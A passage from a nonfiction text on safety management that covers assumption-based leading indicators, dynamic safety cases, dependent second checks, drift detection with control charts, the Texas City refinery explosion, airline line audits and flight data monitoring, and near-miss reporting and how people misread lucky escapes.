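The systems engineer Nancy Leveson has developed a general method for catching assumptions like Lewry's before they cause harm. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) starts from the idea that every safe design rests on assumptions about equipment, people and management. Some are wrong from the beginning, and others become wrong as conditions change. A useful leading indicator is a sign that a particular assumption has failed or is weakening. Part of the method comes from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed mainly for the US Army.

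People can first list their assumptions by asking, for each serious accident they want to prevent, who is supposed to stop it and what has to be true for them to succeed. Leveson then ranks the indicators by the severity of the harm they are meant to prevent. She does not estimate how likely each assumption is to fail, only whether it could plausibly fail during the life of the system. Numerical estimates can be badly wrong for new technology. Engineers had assumed one dangerous battery failure per 10 million flight hours on the Boeing 787, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

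This avoids false precision, but almost any assumption about human behaviour could plausibly fail, so the test removes few of them. Sorting them then depends mostly on the severity ranking.

Each indicator on the list needs a way to check it, a time to check it and an action to take if the assumption proves false. Someone must also be responsible. A company running the *Herald* in 1986 might have written entries like these:

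| Assumption | Harm if false | Sign of failure | Owner | Review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors are shut before the ship sails | The ship floods and capsizes | No report, or no light showing "shut" | Master | Every sailing | Stay at the berth |
| The loading officer stays until the doors are shut | An open door goes unnoticed | An observer sees the officer leave early | Safety manager outside operations | Monthly, and after any change of route or crew numbers | Change the sailing routine to give the officer time |
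| Masters know about open-door incidents on other ships | The same failure happens again | A master asked about the latest incident has not heard of it | Company safety director | Every three months | Brief every master and review the standing orders |

Ownership is easy to neglect when several organisations share a task. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers had assumed that pilots would follow TCAS over a conflicting instruction from a ground controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. According to Leveson, one of the airlines had not been giving this training for a long time, and apparently nobody was responsible for making sure that it did. Two controllers were also supposed to be on duty, but the Swiss control centre had been running with one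 at night. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's audible collision alarm, and the controller did not know, so silence seemed to mean that there was no problem, as it had on the *Herald*.

The owner should not be someone who gains from leaving the assumption unquestioned. For the same reason, Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring, and that organisations should agree on the response before an indicator changes. Managers find it easier to explain away bad news when they have not yet decided how to respond to it. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, a 1982 audit found many of the faults that later contributed to the 1984 gas release, but the company did not make sure anyone corrected them.

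Review dates can come from the assumption itself. TCAS's designers assumed that air traffic might reach 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990 and would go no higher for the next 20 years. That assumption needed a review by 2010, or sooner if traffic grew faster than expected. Other reviews should follow an event, such as a new route or a cut in staff. Leveson calls such a planned trigger a signpost.

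The evidence that the method is useful is encouraging but thin. When Dokas and colleagues applied a related technique to a drinking water plant, they identified 43 warning signs, only six of which the staff were already using. The plant added 14 to its safety management system, which suggests managers thought them worth monitoring, but Leveson does not report whether incidents became rarer.

### Safety cases updated in service

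In many industries, the safety case is the natural place to record these assumptions. It is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Operators usually write it before the system first runs, so parts of it rest on predictions about how people will behave. Experience will almost certainly contradict some of these predictions. Kelly and McDermid concluded from published work and discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers that many safety cases leave their assumptions implicit. Engineers then have to do a good deal of investigation to find out what a change affects.

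They propose drawing the argument as a diagram that links each claim to the claims, evidence and assumptions that support it. When something in the real world contradicts one of these items, an engineer crosses it out and follows the links to everything that depends on it. The engineer then repairs the argument, which may mean changing the operation, and checks whether the repair has damaged another part of the argument.

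Suppose the ferry company had drawn such a diagram. The claim that the *Herald* left port with its doors shut would have rested on the claim that the loading officer saw them secured, which would have rested on the assumption that the officer had time to stay on the car deck. When the ship moved to a route with fewer officers, the company would have had to cross out that assumption and find new support for both claims, perhaps from an indicator light.

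The diagram helps only after someone has recognised the change as a challenge, which Kelly and McDermid acknowledge can be extremely difficult. A small change in operators' habits may look harmless to the person who maintains the document. One response is to connect the argument to data from the operation. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term "dynamic safety case" for this in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a later version that uses counts of events in service to revise the probabilities engineers assumed at the start. These counts can also reveal drift.

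UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, already requires safety performance indicators that monitor for violations of the claims in a safety case, as *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains. But *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) finds that existing approaches give limited guidance on how to keep an argument up to date, and Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, still describe practical applications as scarce. Supervisory assumptions are probably among the harder ones to monitor automatically, because a sensor that records whether a door is shut cannot easily detect whether the officer who signed the form had looked.

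### How much a second check adds

Organisations that doubt a check often add another one. Suppose each of two checkers misses 5% of faults. If their misses are independent, 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of faults will get past both checkers. If the second checker misses half of the faults that the first one missed, 2.5% will get past both, which is ten times as many.

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Faults both miss | Faults that get through, per 10,000 |
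|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 25 |
| 20% | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 100% | 5% | 500 |

In the bottom row, the second check adds nothing, as happens when the second checker looks only at the first one's signature. The master of the *Herald* was in much the same position, because he depended on the officers and crew below for any information about the doors.

A second checker can also make the first one less careful. If the first checker used to miss 5% of faults but now misses 10% because someone else will look later, and the second misses half of those, 5% still get through. The organisation is then paying a second person for no extra protection. In the worst case, each person assumes the other is doing the job and neither does it, which Leveson lists among the risks of shared control.

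Engineers also wrongly assume that backup equipment will fail independently. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, meant to seal the well in an emergency, had backup units, but they shared a failure mode. Years before the *Challenger* accident, tests had shown that the two O-rings could not be relied on to fail independently. According to Leveson, nobody recorded this in the database that NASA used for the launch decision. People who share training, information or a deadline can also share a weakness. The separate teams setting the arresting gear on the *Enterprise* could catch one another's slips, but they all took their figures from the same tower.

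Scoring each checker separately cannot reveal this dependence, so an organisation has to record both checkers' results on the same items. If the first checker misses 500 of 10,000 faults, the second might miss 250 of those 500 and another 250 of the 9,500 that the first caught. Each checker then has a miss rate of 5%, but together they miss 250 faults, ten times the 25 expected if their misses were independent.

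One way to test whether two checkers miss faults independently is to plant known faults in a simulator or a set of practice records and have both people check them without seeing each other's answers. If each checker misses about 5% of faults, the first will miss about ten out of 200. An independent second checker will probably miss none or one of those ten, while one who shares half of the first checker's misses will miss about five. Five out of ten is strong evidence against independence but a poor estimate of the true share, which could be from about 19% to 81%. It takes less work to improve the estimate by collecting faults that first checkers have missed and giving them to second checkers, mixed in with sound items. The planted faults must resemble real ones, and nobody should leave one in a system that people are about to use.

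Results from ordinary work can be misleading because nobody knows how many faults both checkers missed. Suppose there are 1,000 real faults and each checker finds 950, with 925 found by both. Together they find 975 and miss 25. A standard method from wildlife surveys estimates the total by multiplying the two checkers' counts and dividing by the overlap. The result is 950 × 950 / 925, or about 976, which suggests that they missed only one fault. The estimate is too low because the method assumes the checkers' results are independent, when some of their agreement comes from shared blind spots. To find the other 24 faults, the organisation needs another source, such as a more thorough inspection of a random sample or a record of faults that turn up later.

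It can also hide the first result from the second checker on a random selection of jobs. If the second checker finds more faults on those jobs, seeing the first result was probably part of the problem. Always hiding it is an easy improvement, although it doesn't address shared training or bad data.

### Which assumptions to re-check

Leveson argues that revisiting assumptions need not be expensive, since designers consider most of them anyway and only have to write them down. Documenting the assumptions behind TCAS took a reasonable amount of effort, although Leveson calls this experience anecdotal. An early version of the method, applied to the safety organisation that NASA set up after the *Columbia* accident, produced a list of 250 potential risks, most of which did not need continual assessment. By comparison, before the accident the shuttle programme had been collecting 600 measures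 a month, none of which had helped to predict it.

The larger burden usually falls on the people doing the checks. Five extra minutes on each of 40 jobs a day adds up to more than three hours, and a tired supervisor may take that time from something more important. Frequent checks can also lose their value, like the buzzer in the train cab. People who feel that their managers doubt everything they do may stop volunteering the reports of problems that supervision depends on.

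An organisation can reduce this damage by the way it checks. A report that every crew gives before every sailing is less likely to feel like an accusation than a sudden inspection of one sailor. Checking the door rather than the person who closed it also helps, as does including senior staff, whose assumptions may be the most dangerous.

Assumptions deserve a check every time if their failure could kill people before anything else revealed it, as with the assumption that a ferry's bow doors are closed. Where the harm would be serious but slower to develop, a periodic audit may be enough, with an immediate review when staffing, workload or equipment changes. Where a reliable process already enforces a rule, occasional checks that people still follow the process may be enough. Supervisors can leave most other assumptions alone, particularly when a failure would be obvious and easy to correct,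 such as a shortage of clean cups on a ferry.

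## Monitoring work as it is actually done

An organisation needs to know how people actually do the work to check its assumptions, and it can learn very little about that from a clean accident record. Suppose a company has completed 1,000 operations without an accident. If the true accident rate were 3 in 1,000, the chance of having no accidents would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 95% confidence, the company can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

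The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* operations with no accidents, the upper limit on the accident rate is about 3/*n*. The *Enterprise*'s million engine settings without a lost aircraft are consistent with a true rate of up to three losses per million. To show that its accident rate is below 1 in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 accident-free operations under much the same conditions, but its crews, equipment and schedules will probably have changed by then.

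Accident counts are also slow to show that risk is rising. If a company carries out 1,000 operations a year and its accident rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it can expect an accident every five years instead of every ten. It could easily go several years after the change without one.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Organisations therefore need to measure things that happen more often than accidents. These include leading indicators, such as the share of equipment inspections finished on time, and lagging indicators, such as injuries and near-misses, which show that something has already gone wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) recommends using both, and compares relying on lagging indicators alone to driving with your eyes on the rear-view mirror.

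Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the outcome in question. A leak comes after the corrosion that caused it but may come before an explosion. A measure can also change early and still be useless. For example, attendance at safety talks might fall months before an unrelated accident.

### Texas City

BP's Texas City refinery collected plenty of safety data, but its managers acted mainly on the wrong measure. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

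The refinery had been getting safer as measured by its injury rate. In July 2004 its managers told a visiting senior executive that the rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might also be the best ever.

Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they are a poor guide to process safety, the control of dangerous materials. At BP's Texas City refinery, the number of times a year that material escaped from equipment rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The Chemical Safety Board took these figures from the Baker panel, a separate review set up by BP, and found that BP had tracked this measure without managing it. Executives considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

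The refinery's computers also held direct evidence of risky start-ups. In the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Above that range, the gauge could not show how full the tower was. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not look for them in the records. The start-up that ended in the explosion deviated in the same way as earlier ones, but went further.

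Better measures alone might not have prevented the disaster. Three people had died at the refinery in 2004, and its business plan for 2005 warned that it would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Managers had heard plenty of bad news, but the injury rate gave them a reason to think they were already dealing with it. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had a similar weakness. EHS Today reported in *CSB* (2007) that the board criticised OSHA's national focus on inspecting sites with high injury rates.

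### Observers in the cockpit

The refinery's managers could have learned more by watching ordinary start-ups. Airlines have a well-documented method for doing this, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which a trained observer sits behind the pilots on a scheduled flight. It grew out of a project that began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots were using what they had learned on a new teamwork course. Delta could not tell this from training sessions. According to ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the UN's aviation agency, pilots in training fly "by the book" because they do not have to balance safety against keeping the airline running.

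Observers record threats, errors and undesired aircraft states, and how the crew responded. A threat is a complication from outside the cockpit, such as a storm or an air traffic controller's mistake. An error is the crew's departure from a procedure or from what the crew or airline intended. It can lead to an undesired state, such as flying too fast on the approach, which reduces the margin of safety. Writing up one flight can take three or four hours. Airline staff then check the entries and correct mistakes, such as an "error" recorded because the crew left out a call that no procedure requires.

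Things often go wrong on flights that end safely. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises 4,532 observed flights. About 80% had at least one crew error, and crews failed to notice or respond to about 45% of the errors. A third of the flights reached an undesired state. The approach was unstable (the aircraft's speed, descent or alignment was outside set limits) on 5% of flights, and only one in twenty of those crews broke off the landing.

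A larger dataset of more than 20,000 observations helps to explain why so few did. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that 87% of unstable approaches ended in an uneventful landing. In another 10%, the aircraft landed too long, too short or well off the centreline. Crews who continued an unstable approach nearly always avoided serious consequences, which creates ideal conditions for the normalization of deviance.

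On 49% of these flights, observers saw at least one deliberate departure from procedure, such as running through a checklist from memory. Flights with no deliberate departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one and 7.5 on flights with two or more. All three groups faced similar numbers of threats, so harder conditions probably do not explain the difference. But careless crews may both break more rules and make more errors, so the figures do not prove that breaking one rule leads to other mistakes. James Klinect, who runs the company that carries out the audits, treats deliberate departures as a measure of drift from written procedures.

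Repeating an audit can show whether a change has worked. After its first audit in 1996, Continental Airlines trained all its pilots to manage errors. An audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches outside the set limits. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, call this the proof of concept for the method. The result is encouraging, but they developed the method, and there was no comparison airline, so other changes over those four years may have contributed.

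An audit covers only a sample of flights, and audits are usually years apart. It can miss rare events, and it will miss any shortcut that becomes common after the observers leave. Observers also have to guess at intentions. If a crew leaves out the same call four or five times, the observers code it as deliberate, a rule Klinect admits is imperfect.

### Recorded flight data

Flight data monitoring can cover every flight. A recorder stores measurements such as speed, height and flap setting, which the airline regularly transfers to a computer on the ground. Software checks data quality and looks for exceedances, which are values outside the aircraft's limits or the airline's procedures. ICAO made such monitoring a standard from January 2005 for air transport aircraft over 27 tonnes, but the American programme described in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) was voluntary.

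A list of exceedances will miss a gradual change that has not yet crossed a limit. The CAA's *CAP 739* (2013), a guide from Britain's aviation regulator, therefore recommends keeping measurements from all flights. If pilots gradually start to touch down further along the runway, the airline can see the trend before any landing exceeds a limit. According to CASA's *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), Australian guidance, complete records also let an airline that has had a tail scrape find out whether that landing was unusual or only slightly different from many others. If it was much like the others, retraining one crew will not solve the problem.

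The recordings show what the aircraft did, but people have to explain why. One airline reviewing go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, found a case where more than 30 seconds passed between selecting the flaps and raising the landing gear. The airline added go-arounds to its next simulator sessions, where crews saw how easily they could forget to raise the gear if the other pilot missed the "positive climb" call. The CAA advises airlines to keep monitoring the original problem and related measures after such a fix, in case the fix has moved the risk elsewhere.

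### Supervisors who step in by exception

Audits and recordings usually provide lessons after the flight, whereas a supervisor watching the work can step in in time to prevent harm. On the carriers, managers practised what Roberts calls management by exception, watching front-line decisions but intervening only when necessary. The ships also had a "buddy system", in which a second crew member observed the first.

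This kind of monitoring depends on what the supervisor can see and hear. It usually results in a quick, unrecorded correction, as with the engine settings on the *Enterprise*. Such corrections may be very common. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management, Resilience, and Learning* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) reports that pilots have to intervene to manage malfunctions on about 20% of flights.

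Supervisors can also get so used to a shortcut they see every day that they no longer recognise it as drift, and anyone's attention can wander during long uneventful periods. At Texas City, no qualified supervisor was present for the start-up, although BP's policy required one.

These interventions would be more useful if supervisors kept a short log of the time, what looked wrong and what they did about it. A rise in entries would be a reason to look for a cause, but a fall is harder to interpret because it could mean that the work has become safer or that supervisors have stopped watching closely.

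### Charts that reveal a slow slide

Monthly figures rise and fall by chance, so an organisation must decide when a change is large enough to investigate. A control chart plots the figures over time and marks the range to expect if nothing has changed. Suppose crews normally complete 98% of required checks, and an auditor samples 200 operations a month at random, with one check in each. The standard deviation of the monthly figure, a measure of its chance variation, is the square root of 0.98 × 0.02 / 200, or about 1 percentage point. Control charts usually place limits three standard deviations from the normal level, so the lower limit here is about 95%.

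If the true completion rate slides to 96%, crews will miss about eight checks in 200 instead of four, but most months will still look acceptable. If managers investigate any month below 95%, meaning at least 11 missed checks, they have only an 18% chance of noticing the problem in a given month. There is a 55% chance that they will miss it for at least three months and a 30% chance that they will miss it for at least six. Investigating at ten missed checks would catch the slide sooner, but with about three times as many false alarms.

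A cumulative-sum chart adds up small shortfalls that would not justify an alarm on their own. Each month, managers subtract 6 from the number of missed checks and add the result to a running total. Six is halfway between the normal four missed checks a month and the eight they want to detect. If the total falls below zero, they set it back to zero, and if it reaches 6, they investigate.

In the example below, the slide to 96% begins in month 4.

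| Month | Missed checks in 200 | Completed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 97.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 98.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 96.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 95.5% | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 96.5% | 5 |
| 7 | 9 | 95.5% | 8 (investigate) |

No month falls below 95%, so the ordinary chart gives no alarm, but the running total passes 6 in the fourth month of the slide. The last month in which the total was zero also gives managers a rough idea of when the slide started. On average, the cumulative-sum chart detects a drop to 96% in 3.6 months, compared with 5.6 for the ordinary chart. It also reduces the chance that the drop will go unnoticed for at least six months from 30% to about 9%. The two charts give false alarms at about the same rate, once in 33 to 35 years if practice stays at 98%.

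These figures assume that one missed check does not make another more likely. If a tired crew skips several checks on the same night, false alarms will be more common. The normal level of 98% also has to stay fixed, as the original standard does in any check for drift.

### A proposal for measures expressed as shares

In February 2026 Krasnovsky proposed a method for detecting drift in shares of a total, where ordinary alarms can be misleading. In one example, a software team splits its week between new features, reliability work and routine operations. Its policy is to spend no more than 1.5 times as long on features as on reliability.

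| | Features | Reliability | Routine operations | Distance from starting point | Features ÷ reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Change A | 44% | 44% | 12% | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Change B | 45% | 23% | 32% | 0.16 | 1.96 |

The distance column shows how far the team has moved in a straight line, using the three shares as coordinates. An alarm set at 0.2 would go off for change A, although the balance between features and reliability is unchanged. It would miss change B, which breaks the policy.

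Krasnovsky would monitor the logarithms of the ratios between shares. The natural logarithm of features divided by reliability stays at 0 after change A and rises to 0.67 after change B, well above the policy limit of 0.41. On a logarithmic scale, doubling and halving are also changes of the same size in opposite directions. The method would then estimate which way the team is drifting and how much further it could drift before breaking a policy.

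Krasnovsky's method is so far only a proposal, with hypotheses to test but no reported trial on real data. A simple chart of the one ratio that matters might work as well. Logarithms need special treatment when a share drops to zero, and a team that halves its hours on everything will appear not to have changed. The method also lets its reference point adjust slowly to harmless changes, so slow drift could move it too. A fixed policy limit, such as the 1.5 in this example, would give some protection.

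### When people know they are being measured

A chart of completed checks usually counts ticks on a form, so it counts a false tick as a success. At Texas City, consultants found a "check the box" habit of going through the motions with safety procedures. Before the explosion, staff had ticked off critical start-up steps that nobody had carried out and marked an outdated procedure as current.

Linking a measure to pay can make this worse. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting completed process safety actions toward bonuses, and the share completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety connected the fall to the bonus change. If that is right, people had been working toward the bonus, and restoring it might have encouraged some to close actions on paper only. Injury rates are also easy to distort, because they fall when workers don't report their injuries.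 The refinery's 2005 plan warned that people were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences".

One response is for an independent auditor to compare the ticks with the equipment, for example for 20 completed checks chosen at random each month. If one tick in ten is false, the auditor has an 88% chance of finding at least one false tick in each month's sample.

People may behave differently when an observer is present. Merritt and Klinect call the result "angel performance", and the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) has several safeguards against it. Observers do not write down names, flight numbers or dates, and a crew can refuse to be observed without giving a reason. Management and the pilots' union sign an agreement not to use the observations for discipline, and the observers are usually people both sides have nominated. Most are the airline's own pilots, typically joined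 by two or three retired pilots from outside. As of 2003, after more than 2,200 audited flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot whom an airline had disciplined over something an observer saw.

These safeguards seem to work at least partly, since some crews openly discuss breaking procedures in front of the observer. Crews may well break more procedures without an observer, in which case the 49% figure is too low. An airline could test this by comparing the rate of unstable approaches in an audit with the rate in its recorded flight data for the same months. It would have to compare overall rates, because the audit does not identify individual flights.

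An airline that promises not to punish anyone cannot single out a crew for retraining when an audit reveals their poor flying. The promise is probably still worth making, since a threatened crew would have hidden the problem anyway. It can have exceptions, and the CAA's guidance on flight data allows action in cases of possible gross negligence.

Several measures together are harder to game than one, because someone who improves one figure on paper will struggle to make the others match. At Texas City, a falling injury rate alongside a rising number of leaks should have prompted questions. But together, 20 charts like the one for completed checks would give a false alarm about every 20 months, and someone has to find time to look at them all. Klinect told a safety conference in 2013 that airlines often hand audit results to staff who are "always fighting the latest crisis", so warnings about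 future problems have to wait. He recommended an independent review board, made up mainly of working pilots, to identify the problems and take solutions to management.

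## Reporting near-misses and learning from them

When two aircraft pass too close to each other, crews and controllers often know things about the event that no instrument recorded. In April 2024, a pilot approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport got an alert from TCAS, the cockpit collision warning system, about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter, and air traffic control had not mentioned it. The crew followed the system's guidance and landed without trouble. The pilot then reported the event to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a national confidential reporting scheme, and suggested better separation between airliners and helicopters along the Potomac River.

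Nine months later an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the river near the airport, killing all 67 people on board. A near-miss report can prevent an accident only if someone connects it with similar events, judges how serious they are and has the authority to change something.

### How the ASRS handles a report

The ASRS grew out of the crash of TWA flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington Dulles Airport in December 1974, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could descend. According to *CALLBACK*, NASA's ASRS newsletter, United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing such details to other pilots. The ASRS began work on 15 April 1976.

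The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the ASRS, and NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, runs it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists pilots, controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and drone crews among the people who report. They can report hazards as well as events.

FAA regulations bar the agency from using an ASRS report in enforcement action against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the event from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not normally fine the reporter or suspend their licence. This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter sent the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found that person in violation of its rules during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, crimes or events that reveal a lack of competence. NASA date-stamps and returns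 the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof that the report arrived in time.

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington collision, describes how reports are then processed. Experts screen each report for hazards and alert the people responsible if a problem looks critical. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and add standard codes so that others can search the reports. The April 2024 report went into the public database, where a search for close calls between airplanes and helicopters near Reagan National finds 33 reports dating back to 1988.

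NASA alerts the authorities to urgent hazards through Alert Bulletins or For Your Information Notices. It also holds monthly safety teleconferences and does special studies on request. But it cannot order an airline to retrain its pilots or the FAA to move a helicopter route.

The system received an average of 11,000 reports a month in the first part of 2025, or about 500 every working day, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). Some years ago, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, but that staff fully processed only 20% of them. Full processing meant contacting the reporter, writing a summary and adding it to the database. That share may have changed, but the database still holds only a selection of the events that people chose to report, so its totals cannot show how often something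 happens.

### Just culture and rising counts

People are more likely to report their own mistakes if they trust their employer to treat them fairly. The NTSB describes a just culture as one with "a fair, just, and consistent response to safety concerns". In practice, this means an organisation does not punish honest errors but may still punish recklessness or lying.

In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report to a committee of managers, union representatives and regulators. An employer cannot use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. The committee accepts a report only if it is timely and reasonably detailed, and any rule-breaking was inadvertent and did not involve gross negligence. Reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or intentional falsification do not qualify.

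In borderline cases, managers often ask whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing one person will leave the next just as likely to make the mistake.

The condition that a violation be inadvertent makes drift harder to find. A pilot who runs through a checklist from memory, as everyone else does, has broken the rule on purpose and has a good reason to keep quiet. Reporting schemes are therefore likely to miss many shortcuts that have become normal, and an organisation needs confidential observation to find them.

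Fair treatment can also make the number of reported near-misses rise while the work is getting safer. Suppose 1,000 near-misses happen in one year and people report 10% of them, or 100. The next year only 800 happen, but people trust the system enough to report 20%, or 160. Reports have risen by 60% although near-misses have fallen by 20%.

Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), people were less likely to report near-misses when NASA's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency emphasised safety over other goals.

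AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA expected its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to receive more than 100,000 reports in 2023, 52% more than in 2020, and credited a healthy safety culture for the record. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation, since the pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic in 2020 and much of the increase probably came from its recovery.

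A falling count is just as ambiguous. Reports to the ACSF's ASAP scheme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic might explain the high January figure, and that training might have improved safety, but it acknowledged that members might be reporting less.

When near-miss reports rise, an organisation can investigate why by comparing them with a measure that does not depend on people's willingness to report, such as recorded flight data. If the recorded events have also risen, the danger has probably increased. If they have stayed level, people are probably reporting more of them.

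### How people judge a lucky escape

Even when people report a near-miss, the managers who read about it may find it reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss (an event in which chance had helped to prevent failure) or a failure. They gave similar ratings after successes and near-misses, but significantly different ratings after failures.

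In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about an earlier near-miss were more likely to take the riskier one. They felt less at risk, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

Some extra confidence after a good outcome can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer estimates a 10% chance of failure because one of ten earlier missions failed. Another mission without a failure lowers the estimate to 1 in 11, or about 9%. But this does not explain why people would feel safer without changing their estimate. A near-miss may also reveal that a safeguard is weaker than anyone thought, which is a reason to raise the estimate.

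Pilots seem to make the same mistake about their own work. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, pilots read about flights that took off into the same conditions but ended differently. They thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than those whose flights were uneventful, but they judged pilots who had close calls much like the uneventful group.

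It is unclear whether expertise helps people see near-misses as warnings. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, from an American occupational health association, describes safety professionals as almost alone in routinely doing so. But Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports a study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which experts on risk and natural disasters showed the same bias as the general public. Both groups chose less flood insurance after a near-miss, and some participants chose none. In a second scenario, people who had escaped a hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate when another threatened.

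The way someone describes a near-miss can change its effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports how people responded to scenarios about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People made riskier decisions after a near-miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they could recognise it as a disaster that almost happened.

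Dillon's *Close encounters* calls these readings "resilient" and "vulnerable" near-misses. The same event can often support either. An airline could accurately summarise the April 2024 report by saying that TCAS detected a helicopter and the crew landed safely. It could just as accurately say that the crew flew an airliner over a helicopter they never saw and no controller had mentioned. The second summary makes it easier to see what might have happened if TCAS had not worked.

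Dillon describes the vulnerable reading as counteracting the resilient one, which is a more modest result than making people more careful than they would have been without any near-miss. Dillon also considers it an open question which reading a group would adopt if its members had experienced different kinds of near-miss, which matters because groups make most safety decisions in large organisations.

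These experiments have other limits. Most of the choices were hypothetical, so a wrong answer had no consequences. The researchers also studied only good outcomes that depended on chance, leaving out last-minute rescues. Their findings may not apply to the corrected engine settings on the *Enterprise*, where a cross-check worked as intended.

### Which near-misses airlines learned from

Real airlines have done better than the participants in these experiments, but only with some kinds of near-miss. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US carriers using data from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from near-misses only when the event fit a category the industry already recognised and people knew that category had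 caused accidents before.

An airline may therefore miss a new danger until it kills someone. The researchers illustrated this with Southwest Airlines flight 1455, which ran off the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Its pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". Such approaches had worked before, even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Investigators thought this one would probably have ended safely on a longer runway.

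Even a precise count can be hard to interpret. The researchers cite a study that used a month of surveillance data to find moments when two aircraft on the ground were within three seconds of a possible collision. None collided. The last column is calculated from the other two and adjusts for how often aircraft encountered one another.

| Airport | Times within three seconds of collision | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
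|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had by far the most close calls, but its rate was slightly lower than Minneapolis's. (The Georgetown article describes Atlanta's rate as 31% higher, which does not follow from these counts.) Memphis had the highest rate, but with only five events, that rate could easily have been much lower or higher in another month. The researchers asked whether many close calls at an airport mean that a collision is more likely, or that its controllers are skilled at moving aircraft close together. This cannot be determined from a count alone, because a count does not show what prevented each collision.

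### Scoring how close an event came

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has reviewed events at American nuclear plants and calculated the probability that each would have led to reactor core damage. Analysts enter the equipment failures that occurred into a computer model of the plant and estimate how likely it was that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event with a core damage probability of at least one in a million counts as a precursor, and one that reaches one in a thousand counts as a significant precursor.

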